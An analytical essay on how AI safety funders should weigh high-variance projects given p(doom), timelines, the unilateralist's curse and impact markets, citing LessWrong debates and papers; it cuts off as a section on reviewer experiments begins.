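Dubins and Savage's result also depends on fairly strict conditions. Dubins later showed that bold play need not be best if the chance of winning changes with the gambler's fortune, even if it always stays below half. With several players, the rule can reverse. *A new class of probabilities in the n-person red-and-black game* (2021) shows that when a player's chance of winning depends on what everyone bets, bold play can be right in a favourable game and timid play in an unfavourable one. In one example, each player does best by betting timidly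 whatever the others do, although they would each expect more if they all bet boldly. Funders could end up in a similar position if each was afraid to be the only one backing an embarrassing project.

### Two meanings of the same p(doom)

The argument so far assumes that the mean margin is known. One commenter on the LessWrong post objected that a high p(doom) may reflect ignorance about what kind of world we live in. If we know that the situation is terrible, people survive only in the 5% of futures where something strange happens, so funding strange projects makes sense. But if we don't know how bad the situation is, that 5% may be worlds where AI systems turn out to be easy to align or where regulation works, and radical projects could ruin those worlds.

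In the threshold model, suppose a funder thinks there is a 95% chance that the mean margin is −6 and a 5% chance that it is +2. With a spread of 1, the probability of survival is 4.9%, almost all of it from the case where the mean is +2. Raising the spread to 1.5 lowers the overall probability to 4.5%, because survival falls from 98% to 91% if the mean is +2 and rises only from about one in a billion to about one in 30,000 if it is −6.

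Suppose a second funder also puts survival at 4.9% but is sure that the mean margin is about −1.66. The same rise in spread increases this funder's estimate of survival to about 13%. Both funders would report the same p(doom), but the second should pay for more variance and the first to avoid it.

The first funder's answer depends on the bad worlds being almost hopeless. If the mean margin there were −4 instead of −6, the gains and losses would roughly cancel. If it were −3, the wider spread would raise overall survival from 5.0% to 6.7%. A funder who could find out which world they were in, and widen the spread only in the bad one, would raise it to 7.0%. That is a reason to prepare some radical projects without launching them, if the warning would come early enough.

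I don't think most people who give a p(doom) have either picture clearly in mind, and many probably believe some mixture of the two. A grantmaker could ask them what the most likely explanation would be if humanity survived. The answer "we got lucky with a long shot" supports funding high-variance projects, while "the problem was easier than I thought" supports not putting the good worlds at risk. The objection is much weaker against a project that might help and almost certainly can't hurt.

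### How far extinction limits the downside

The claim on LessWrong that extinction limits the downside of unusual projects is partly right, and it is easy to calculate how much this helps.

Suppose a project will either add ten percentage points to the probability of survival or reduce it to zero. If the current probability of survival is s and the project succeeds with probability q, launching it changes the probability of survival to q(s + 0.1). The project is worth launching if this exceeds s, which requires q > s/(s + 0.1). When s is 50%, the project needs a success rate above 5/6. When s is 5%, it needs more than 1/3, and when s is 1%, more than 1/11.

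Most bold projects would probably neither succeed nor cause ruin. If a project can also achieve nothing, only the ratio of its chance of success to its chance of ruin matters. In this example, success has to be more than half as likely as ruin if the chance of survival is 5%, and more than five times as likely if it is 50%. The required ratio is therefore ten times lower when p(doom) is high, but a project with a 1% chance of success and a 3% chance of ruin still doesn't meet it.

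The size of the gain also matters. Suppose the chance of survival is 5%, and a project would add one percentage point if it succeeds but reduce the chance to zero if it fails. The project is worthwhile only if its probability of success is above 5/6. The same threshold applies to a project that would add ten points when the chance of survival is 50%.

The floor of zero is irrelevant for projects that can't eliminate nearly all of the remaining chance of survival. A project that will either add or subtract one percentage point needs better than even odds to be worthwhile, whether survival stands at 5% or 50%. One point would be an enormous effect for a single grant, and most grants surely have much smaller effects. So for nearly all real grants, a high p(doom) doesn't justify a bad ratio of likely benefit to likely harm. It matters most for a few drastic projects, where a mistake about the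 odds would also do the most harm.

The floor also exists only if extinction is the worst possible result, and some people fear outcomes they consider worse than extinction.

### Log-odds and "playing to your outs"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, has proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction. With base-2 logarithms, a project that doubles the odds gains one bit, whether it raises the probability of survival from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to about 67%.

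He called this measure "dignity", partly as a joke, and meant it to help people keep working when their efforts would probably fail. Raising humanity's chances from 0.001% to 0.002% gains as many bits as raising them from one in two to two in three, though it may feel like achieving nothing.

Choosing projects to maximise log-odds favours or penalises variance in nearly the opposite cases to the threshold model. Suppose the chance of survival is 5%, and a project is equally likely to raise it to 10% or lower it to 1%. The average is 5.5%, so anyone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival should accept the project. But the average log-odds correspond to a 3.2% chance, so someone maximising log-odds should refuse it. Above 50%, this bias against variance becomes a bias towards it. If the chance of survival is 95%, a project equally likely to raise it to 99% or lower it to 90% reduces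 the average to 94.5% but improves the average log-odds.

Taken literally, the rule penalises variance when survival is unlikely and rewards it when survival is likely. It could make a funder avoid learning humanity's true chances, since bad news would subtract more bits than good news would add. A coherent funder who cares only about survival should use the ordinary probability of survival instead.

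One defence of the measure is that it works as a short-term guide when many opportunities lie ahead. A gambler who plans to make many bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, even though the expected value is positive, because after ten such bets the chance of having any money left is only about 0.1%. Similarly, if survival will take a long series of improvements, each raising the odds by a small factor, it makes sense not to risk the whole remaining chance on the first one. This defence is weaker when timelines are short, because there are fewer later opportunities to protect.

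In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but finds the talk of dying demotivating. He takes his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A player who is far behind gains nothing from losing by less, so they should work out which unlikely draws could win the game and play as though one were coming.

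Ladish says that his strategy is identical to Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs, although this sounds like an argument for high-variance projects and has the same logic as the first row of the table. He says it doesn't justify carrying out bad plans, and that most crazy or violent ones are unlikely to work. For someone who has no outs, playing to them means looking for some, such as new alignment strategies or exceptionally talented researchers.

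Both writers worry about people who assume that something convenient is true because they would be doomed otherwise. One such assumption may be tolerable, but the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes four of them, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for 0.16% of the possible futures. Ladish distinguishes these "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right in any successful plan. It is reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail.

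Several commenters thought that the card game was a poor guide because players know which cards are in their deck. One stressed that people will never know all their outs, so a person who plays to the ones they can think of may destroy others that they haven't noticed. Another said that one out may be for the next few turns to go less badly than expected, in which case sensible, generic play will usually beat a desperate gamble. This is the mixed-worlds objection again. A third doubted that the advice would scale, since a hundred people each playing to their own outs would often work at cross-purposes.

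Ladish replied to some of this that he thought a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than a surplus of dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that hearing "all your plans will fail" had hurt their motivation. That may be a good reason to change the slogan, but it doesn't help a grantmaker decide whether a proposed out is real.

### Which projects finish in time

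Timelines raise a separate issue from p(doom), since a person can think that AI will arrive in three years and probably be safe. Short timelines mainly limit how long a project can take.

Suppose that transformative AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year, and that the median wait is five years. The chance is then about 13% a year, and a project that takes t years has a probability of 2^(−t/5) of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

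| Median wait for transformative AI | 2-year project finishes first | 15-year project finishes first | How much more valuable the long project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 76% | 12.5% | 6.1 times |
| 10 years | 87% | 35% | 2.5 times |
| 20 years | 93% | 59% | 1.6 times |

These figures overstate how useful slow projects are, since they count results that arrive just before transformative AI, when they are of little use. But a funder who is unsure about timelines shouldn't dismiss slow projects. Someone who gives equal weight to a five-year median and a twenty-year median should give the 15-year project about a 36% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, nearly three times the chance given by someone who is sure of the five-year median.

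A project's speed is separate from its variance. Human intelligence amplification is bold, and is the LessWrong post's main example of a project with a long upside tail, but it is probably slow, so short timelines count heavily against it. Relocating a whistleblower is unusual and quick. Evaluations are ordinary and quick, while some ordinary work, such as persuading schoolchildren to become safety researchers, is very slow. A funder with short timelines should drop slow projects, whether bold or ordinary, and will not necessarily end up with a bolder portfolio.

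Even the claim that funders should concentrate on short timelines is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares how much good a given effort would do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques suit short timelines, while longer ones suit outreach to students, support for junior politicians who may later hold higher office, and building up AI safety research in China.

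Forethought concludes that experienced people who can start work now probably have the most influence on preventing an AI takeover if timelines are short, while funders probably have the most around 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start organisations or train researchers. In a slower transition, funders might also be able to hire many human-level AI workers that people can still control.

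The note also argues that preventing a takeover is worth more in some worlds than in others. Mia and Will, who made its estimates, think a future without a takeover would be about 29% and 54% more valuable, respectively, if full automation came in 2035 instead of 2027. On those figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Most of the inputs are guesses, and according to the note, estimates made on another day could easily have reversed the ranking. I would put more weight on its practical point that money takes time to turn into useful work.

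### Money, reputation and learning on a short horizon

Saving for later looks like a mistake if AI may soon make money useless or humanity extinct. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend. In the model, a single funder spends some of its money on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, much like Φ in the threshold model.

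They found that funders should usually spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with the at most 3% they were spending at the time. When AI safety is hard, the best rate is about 35% a year if the median arrival date is 2030, roughly 8% if it is 2040, and 5% if it is 2050. When safety is easy, the rate changes less, from about 25% to 15%.

The S-shape explains part of this. Extra preparedness hardly changes the probability of success on the flat left end of the curve, but changes it a lot in the steep middle. A funder who can reach the steep part should spend heavily to get there, while one who will stay on the flat part regardless should spend more steadily. A funder who could reach the steep part only after a few decades of saving may do best to bet on long timelines even if short ones are more likely, though Cook and Corlouer found this was only occasionally right.

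These numbers are fragile. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each estimate, sometimes no more. It also assumes that spending can't delay AI, which is one of the main aims of radical projects. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, which gives a best spending rate of at most 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline, though its author says the model isn't correct. Both models support spending faster when timelines are shorter, but their recommended rates differ by a factor of seven.

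Savings can also disappear for ordinary reasons. Cook's estimate of the money available in October 2022 used a $17 billion valuation of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month.

None of this shows that funders should take bigger risks with each grant. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder decides how much to spend and when, but not whether to fund safe or risky projects. Spending quickly can even make risky projects less attractive, because it leaves less money to expand a pilot that works.

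Similar reasoning can apply to personal finances. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 post, describes its author's decision to sell OpenAI shares in 2025, mostly because money is useful only to people who are alive to spend it. The author reasoned that if they were still alive in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless one way or another. The post recommends that even people who expect catastrophe give some thought to the minority of worlds that survive. It distinguishes this hedging from work that changes the probability of survival. Funders should make the same distinction, because a scholarship whose benefits arrive in 2045 loses value as p(doom) rises, while a project that could prevent the catastrophe may not.

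How short timelines affect the value of reputation depends on when it will be useful. The LessWrong author argues that reputation is worth little if the world is about to end. But suppose reputation matters only for the influence over AI developers that remains when transformative AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer guess that this influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years. If the annual chance of arrival is constant, an average of 36% of today's influence remains with a median arrival time of five years, and 12% with a median of twenty. On these assumptions, today's reputation is about three times as valuable under the shorter timeline, because more of it lasts until it is needed.

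If influence does an equal amount of good every year until AI arrives, short timelines lower its value by only about a quarter, because most of the influence would have faded within a few years anyway. The argument on LessWrong is strongest for someone who is sure that a respectable field would fail too. A funder who hopes that a government will listen to safety researchers in 2028 has strong reason not to embarrass those researchers in 2027, because they would have no time to recover.

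Short timelines also leave less time to learn. A funder who makes two-year grants and expects AI in five years can see the results of two rounds before then. Two rounds are enough to drop an obvious failure, but not to judge a project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. The funder therefore has to rely more on the initial estimate, which is a weak basis for funding a bold project.

### When the danger doesn't end

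High risk can also make success less valuable, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in "High risk, low reward", which Harris summarises. Thorstad starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, and every century that people survive has the same value.

If the risk is r per century and each century is worth v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving later risks alone, adds fv. This doesn't depend on r, so halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century.

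A reduction of one percentage point is therefore worth less when the continuing risk is higher. It is worth half a century at a continuing risk of 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century at 20%. Saving people from this century's catastrophe achieves less if another one will probably kill their descendants soon afterwards.

This changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but only 0.1% in every later one, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about ten centuries, or 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is passing through a short, dangerous period. Thorstad finds three arguments for it unconvincing: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets.

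One commenter on the summary complained that the paper deals with advanced AI only in a footnote, although AI is the main reason many people believe the hypothesis. These people expect that an AI system that did what people wanted could protect humanity from most other dangers. Another commenter replied that this expectation was unproven and needed its own paper. The reply seems fair, but Thorstad's argument still has limited force against people who have reasons to expect such a system.

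When a funder compares two AI safety projects, the value of the future normally cancels out, but it doesn't if one project reduces the risk briefly and the other reduces it permanently. Suppose AI posed a 10% risk of extinction every year, indefinitely. A project that removed all of the risk for one year, perhaps by buying up a supply of chips, would add one year to humanity's expected future, while a project that permanently halved the risk would add ten years.

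## Theory: how bold projects can make things worse

Few harmful grants would by themselves reduce the chance of survival to zero, so the losses from many of them can add up. Suppose the chance of survival is 5%, and a hundred projects each remove a hundredth of what remains. No single project lowers the chance by more than 0.05 percentage points, but together they lower it to 1.8%.

### Harms that extinction doesn't cap

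These losses matter most in worlds that would have survived anyway, but someone who is sure there are no such worlds will think there is nothing to lose. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader described how people can become this sure without noticing. They decide that the world needs more time, think of a plan to delay AI that has terrible side effects, and find it reasonable because there seems to be no other way. They assume, without ever asking, that nobody on Earth has a better approach or will ever find one.

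Ladish replied to such worries that in most worlds where people survive, someone will have found a way to win and pursued it. One commenter on *Let's fund weird AI safety projects* goes further and assumes that alignment has already failed, leaving only political and economic interventions. If that is right, there is little to lose, but a funder who is 80% confident in the premise still has to consider what a project would do in the other 20% of cases.

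A project can also make advanced AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. Even if everyone will die when the technology arrives, bringing it forward by a year would take away about eight billion years of life, or more than a hundred million full lifetimes.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) lists accidental harms of work on existential risk, including shorter timelines, fiercer competition between AI companies, dangerous experiments and publicity for dangerous information. Safety research can shorten timelines by making AI systems easier to control and therefore easier to sell. Fear of a rival can also shorten them. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could produce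 a chain reaction and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The risk of accelerating AI development is a weaker objection to bold projects in particular, because conventional research may accelerate it more. Some critics of Open Philanthropy's technical grants say the grants favour methods that will work on today's systems but fail on much more capable ones. In their view, the grants help companies build stronger systems sooner without making the eventual dangerous ones safe. A funder who agreed would have a reason to prefer, for example, outreach through churches to research on another way of training models.

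The LessWrong author answers worries about reputation by saying that extinction is the default either way. This compares only the most likely outcomes and leaves out the odds. If embarrassment lowers the chance of survival from 5% to 4%, extinction is still the default, but humanity has lost a fifth of its chance of surviving. The author's answer works only if the field's reputation hardly affects that chance.

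Reputational damage from a bold project often falls on people who had no part in the decision to pursue it. A commenter on the LessWrong post, from a group that advises AI whistleblowers, listed several unusual services that somebody should build, such as tools to help employees coordinate around red lines, but added that offering them might compromise the group's own position. A separate organisation could take that risk, provided outsiders didn't treat the two groups as one movement.

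Nobody knows whether Yudkowsky and the community around him have done more to persuade people that AI is a risk or to put them off, and there are anecdotes on both sides. After Yudkowsky published his "dignity" post, one LessWrong user described a brother who wouldn't engage with arguments about AI risk because the community seemed to him like a cult. The same user knew of somebody with enormous cultural influence who lost interest after hearing that the community had links to the alt-right. Another user replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would believe there was a problem.

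How weird a project seems also depends on the audience. Work with churches, for example, may look strange to a grantmaker but quite normal to a senator. A devout Christian commenting on the LessWrong post thought such work was badly underfunded, partly because many religious groups already inform their communities and have ties to experienced lobbyists.

Bold projects can also do harm more slowly, by crowding out better ones. A weak team can use up money, talent or goodwill that a better team needs, and a public failure can make people unwilling to hear the idea again. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that scattered activism also divides effort and creates uncertainty, which reduces the pressure selfish actors feel to change. A grantmaker explaining a rejection on another thread didn't object to a 1% chance of something really great, but worried that funding work with no serious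 prospects would attract grifters and make the field a worse place to be.

Waiting for a better team can be the right choice even if transformative AI might arrive first. In a 2023 debate about AI safety funding, one participant warned that careless campaigns to slow AI could spoil "later, better efforts", and another asked how much later those efforts would be. Suppose a team that is ready now has a 2% chance of success, a better team would have a 10% chance, and the first team's failure would rule out the second attempt. Waiting is right if the better team has more than a 20% chance of being ready before transformative AI arrives. If the median time until arrival is five years, and the chance of arrival is the same each year, the better team could take more than 11 years to get ready and waiting would still be right. If the first team's failure only halved the better team's chances, the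 limit would be just under seven years. Both figures assume that the better team will certainly appear, which it may not.

The discussion so far treats extinction as the worst possible result, but people who work on suffering risks, or s-risks, worry about futures with so much suffering that an empty world would be better. Brian Tomasik has argued that an AI system that almost shares human values could pose a greater s-risk than one that ignores them, because it might keep conscious beings in existence but get something important about their lives wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies conflicts in which powerful AI systems might threaten to cause suffering to get their way.

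Suppose a future worse than extinction is ten times as bad as a good future is good, counting extinction as zero. A project that raises the chance of a good future by one percentage point does more harm than good if it also raises the chance of such a future by more than a tenth of a point. The usual reply is that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. The factor of ten is also a moral judgement that no evidence can settle, and ordinary alignment research could produce a near miss as easily as a bold project could.

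### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful funders will misjudge some projects, and these mistakes matter more when there are many funders. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it. If N funders judge independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 41% for five funders and 65% for ten.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any one of several people can go ahead alone, even if none of them is selfish or biased. Their judgements may be accurate on average, but the most optimistic person decides whether the project happens. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large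 areas of farmland.

Sharing evidence and reasoning may be enough to settle the disagreement. When people can't confer, or when the information is itself dangerous, each person can correct their estimate by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this correction for a model in which projects are worth zero on average and errors are as large as the real differences between projects. A person acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and to 1 with four. A lone decision-maker would therefore approve half of all projects, while each member of a group of four would individually approve only about a quarter.

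People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or make an honest guess at how a vote would go and act on it. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, though it has other drawbacks. American microbiologists made a collective decision in 1974, when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. It held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following February.

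The opposite mistake occurs when any one person can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic judgement decides. If five funders all have to agree and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, they will block it 41% of the time.

The table shows how often a project gets funded under different rules when five funders judge it independently. In the last column, the project is good but strange enough that each funder has only a 30% chance of seeing its value.

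| Approvals needed | Harmful project, each approves 10% of the time | Good ordinary project, each approves 90% of the time | Good strange project, each approves 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Two of five | 8% | over 99.9% | 47% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% | 16% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% | 0.2% |

Among ordinary projects, a majority vote stops nearly all the harmful ones and hardly any good ones. But it would also stop most good strange projects. If the LessWrong author is right that grantmakers reject such ideas because they don't seem normal, a majority vote would make this worse. How much good would be lost depends on how many strange projects are good, which nobody knows.

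These figures also assume that the funders' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same adviser, they may approve the harmful project together 10% of the time, and no voting rule will help. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gave the example of a religion whose followers all take their opinion from one guru. An action that the guru supports looks multilateral, even though only one person has thought about it. The commenter suggested that people develop their own views but combine them before doing anything important.

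The essay argues that the historical record supports acting alone. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. People who want to act alone already face punishment, tribal loyalty, lost promotions and the difficulty of finding a better way, so a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle. The essay argues that opponents of a project should name a specific harm rather than appeal to such a principle.

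Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, whose colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. But they suspect people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and they note that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Some commenters on the essay added that many of its heroes faced opponents with different values, while the model assumes everyone wants the common good. Others thought modern technology makes mistakes harder to reverse, though one commenter replied that people in every age could have said the same.

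AI safety funders probably fit the model better than Ellsberg's colleagues did, since most of them want to prevent a catastrophe. They don't fit it perfectly, because they disagree about which AI companies to trust and some have friends or investments in those companies. A vote among funders would also leave out people who stopped funding the field because they thought it was doing harm. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that a vote among people able to act can favour action for this reason.

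### The 2023 argument over rejected projects

AI safety funders argued about the curse in 2023, after Kat Woods of Nonlinear, a group that supports AI safety projects, announced a new funding programme on Facebook. Applicants would fill in one form that more than 50 funders could read. Woods wanted to encourage people whose applications had failed, because evaluation is noisy and even the best funders make mistakes.

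Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy agreed about the noise but pointed out that a harmful project will also find a funder if it applies to enough of them. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications in this area, though far from all, seemed harmful in expectation rather than just poor value. With 50 independent funders, a harmful project that each has a 10% chance of approving is almost certain to be funded. If each has a 1% chance of approving it, the project still has about a 39% chance of being funded.

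Caleb Parikh, the executive director of EA Funds, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get funding in the past year. He thought existing funders could already support so many projects that a good number of those they passed over looked net negative to them or had little upside. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for the same organisation, replied with a list of missed opportunities, nearly all of them ordinary. It included another evaluations organisation, a new regranting programme, better pay for independent researchers, and applications that would have passed the lower bar of a year earlier. Larsen was confident that some of those applications were good in expectation.

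Woods answered that the donors were already giving money away, and that a shared channel would let them warn one another. She also thought that if you asked a hundred informed people about a project, you would rarely find a majority who considered it harmful. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because counting opinions ignores how much good or harm each person expects. If 70 people think a project would do one unit of good and 30 think it would do ten units of harm, the majority approves, but their average estimate is 2.3 units of harm.

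Funders may not warn each other about harmful projects either. Their doubts are often about the applicant's character, and a funder who passes them on gains little and may make an enemy. Someone in the later discussion pointed out that a grantmaker usually stops investigating once an application is clearly below the bar, and so never finds out whether the project is dangerous or just weak. A grantmaker can be confident that a quarter of all applications are harmful much more easily than they can identify which ones.

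The same person proposed a random panel of three informed people, who would keep an application out of the network only if all three thought it harmful. If 60% of qualified people would approve a project, the panel would stop it about 6% of the time. If only 20% would approve it, the panel would stop it about half the time. This rule would reject fewer strange ideas than a majority vote, but it would also let through many projects that most people oppose.

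Two other participants distrusted the whole argument, saying that people had used it to concentrate decisions among a few people. One cited Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI as a reason not to trust those few. The other said that, in their experience, the people who warned most often about harm from other people's projects had done the most harm themselves. These objections don't refute Zabel or Parikh, but the evidence Zabel and Parikh gave is hard to check, because they were reporting their own judgements of projects that mostly never happened. Nobody in the debate had a record of what rejected projects did after finding money elsewhere.

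### Keeping the gains and passing on the losses

The curse arises even when everyone wants the common good. A different problem arises when the people who choose a gamble share in its gains but not its losses.

Economists say that a failing firm may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose a firm owes $100 million and has $80 million. If it closes now, its lenders get all $80 million and its owners get nothing. The owners could instead take a gamble that has a 20% chance of turning the $80 million into $180 million and an 80% chance of leaving $40 million. On average the gamble leaves $68 million, a loss of $12 million. But the owners' expected share rises from zero to $16 million, while the lenders' falls from $80 million to $52 million. The story of the FedEx trip to Las Vegas usually leaves out the risk to the company's creditors.

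A grantee can be in a similar position. If a bold project succeeds, its founder may become famous and raise more money. If it achieves nothing, the founder loses some time. If it slightly reduces everyone's chance of survival, probably nobody will know. Funders remember people who cause obvious trouble, which limits this problem somewhat, but much of the harm in this field would not be obvious.

Impact markets could make these incentives much stronger. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares them to venture capital for charity. Someone with a good idea sells shares in the project to investors. If the project succeeds, foundations or other altruistic donors buy the shares, and the investors profit.

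Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that the problem arises because a share can't be worth less than nothing. A project that does terrible damage leaves its investors no worse off than one that achieves nothing. For example, a project might have a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm, for an average of $350,000 of harm. Its shares are still worth $100,000 today, because they have a 10% chance of selling for $1 million. If the project costs $60,000 to run, investors have good reason to fund it, even if they all know it is harmful on average.

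With ordinary grants, one enthusiastic funder can already support a project that everyone else opposes. Impact markets add a second way for bad projects to get money, because a reckless project that succeeds by luck can look wise afterwards. One proposed remedy is for the final buyers to pay for the lesser of what a project achieved and what it seemed likely to achieve at the start. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that enough buyers would do this, because it is simpler to pay for results you like, hindsight makes lucky projects look safer than they were, and the highest bidder sets the price even if the others are prudent.

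Commenters suggested requiring project founders to buy insurance against harm or post collateral that they would lose if the project did harm. Either would give founders something to lose, but the insurance has to start before the outcome is known. One commenter imagined Bob, whose project has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. If Bob buys insurance only when he sells his shares, he buys it only after a success, when there is no harm left to insure. Another commenter expected exchanges that demanded collateral to lose business to exchanges that didn't. Insurance also wouldn't help with the worst outcome in AI safety, human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

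The team building impact markets replied that they had spent nearly a year thinking about such risks. They said that prize contests already reward people for results, and that nobody can stop a rich person from paying for past work. They also expected large benefits. If only a tenth of projects succeed, a funder who pays only for successes has a tenth as many to assess, and investors from many backgrounds can look for promising people whom the funder would never meet. They nonetheless agreed to cancel a contest planned for July and set up a working group on the risks. Their defence is stronger in fields such as malaria, where a programme that goes wrong leaves evidence, than in AI, where people still disagree about whether founding some of the leading companies was good or bad for safety.

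### Breaking rules in desperation

In the same post that proposed measuring progress in log-odds, Yudkowsky argued against bold plans that involve lying, breaking the law or hurting people. He thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them tend to answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. He also thinks first impressions of such plans are wildly optimistic. He wrote that in a problem as unforgiving as AI alignment, a plan that seems certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none.

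He adds that rule-breaking destroys things the world would need to survive. In the worlds he thinks might survive, people with resources and clear heads are ready to use an unexpected opportunity when it appears. If those people have spent years deceiving everyone, nobody will have a reason to believe them when they ask for help.

One reader disagreed, arguing that an unethical strategy was worth adopting if it improved the odds of survival by even one in 100,000. Someone replied that people often get the sign wrong when they judge changes that small. An unlikely side effect is enough to reverse the sign, because a 1% chance of lowering the probability of survival by one in 500 is an expected loss of one in 50,000, twice the claimed gain. One of the reader's suggestions was to halt the world's semiconductor supply chains indefinitely, and nobody can rule out a side effect of that size for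 such a plan.

A pessimist can support some of the strangest projects on LessWrong and still refuse to break the rules for them. Yudkowsky, for example, questioned doing something bad when everyone would almost certainly die anyway. But when a reader brought up human augmentation, he said he would favour starting on it, although he didn't expect there to be enough time.

One reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* advised against getting too clever, and predicted that a psychological warfare campaign against OpenAI would backfire on the people running it. Another observed that frightened people tend to look for extreme strategies that use up the trust other groups depend on without solving the problem.

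A third person thought that Ladish's slogan would probably help most readers but worried about the exceptions, because it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves alignment. If one dangerous plan does as much harm as a hundred good ones do good, the slogan has to inspire more than a hundred good plans for each dangerous one to do more good than harm. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans are often bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo. This is only partly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

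### What a funder can check beforehand

A funder can't measure most of these harms in advance, but can usually tell whether anyone could undo the project. A set of evaluations can stop when the grant ends, but published instructions for doing something dangerous stay public. It is harder to judge a plan to buy a large supply of AI chips and keep them out of use, because the buyer could resell the chips but the purchase might also encourage manufacturers to build more factories. Paying in instalments helps only if the damage would become visible before the next payment, and an early review would not have caught the damage from Austin's rabbits.

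The funder can also ask who would bear the loss. A whistleblower who agrees to relocate has accepted the risk, but a policy group that loses its meetings with officials because of somebody else's stunt has not. A funder could consult such groups before paying for the stunt, and could ask the applicant to act under its own name without claiming to speak for AI safety. Paying for the work in advance, with no bonus for a spectacular result, reduces the incentive to gamble. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt recommend this for anyone setting up an impact market.

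It also matters whether anyone else could stop the project once it has begun. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about decentralised markets, which no accountable person can shut down. A funder can ask for a board with the power to end the project. It can also find out whether other funders have turned the project down, and why. One participant in the 2023 debate suggested giving those reasons to a trusted third party, who would put a funder in touch with the people who had said no.

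Requiring a second independent approval is a simple safeguard, but it also makes good unusual projects less likely to be funded. With five funders, it cuts the harmful project's chance of funding from 41% to 8%, and the good strange project's chance from 83% to 47%. Funders could reasonably require it only for irreversible projects and let any one willing funder support the rest.

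## Experiments: how reviewers treat novel and risky proposals

The LessWrong author believes that grantmakers turn down strange projects because they are strange. Scientists have long made a similar complaint about their own funders. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe a worry that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) avoids risk, partly because it demands preliminary findings. A list of rejected proposals can't show whether strangeness was the reason, because the strange ones may also have been worse. Experimenters can test this better by randomly choosing who reviews each proposal, or what reviewers know about it.

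### Novelty and expertise

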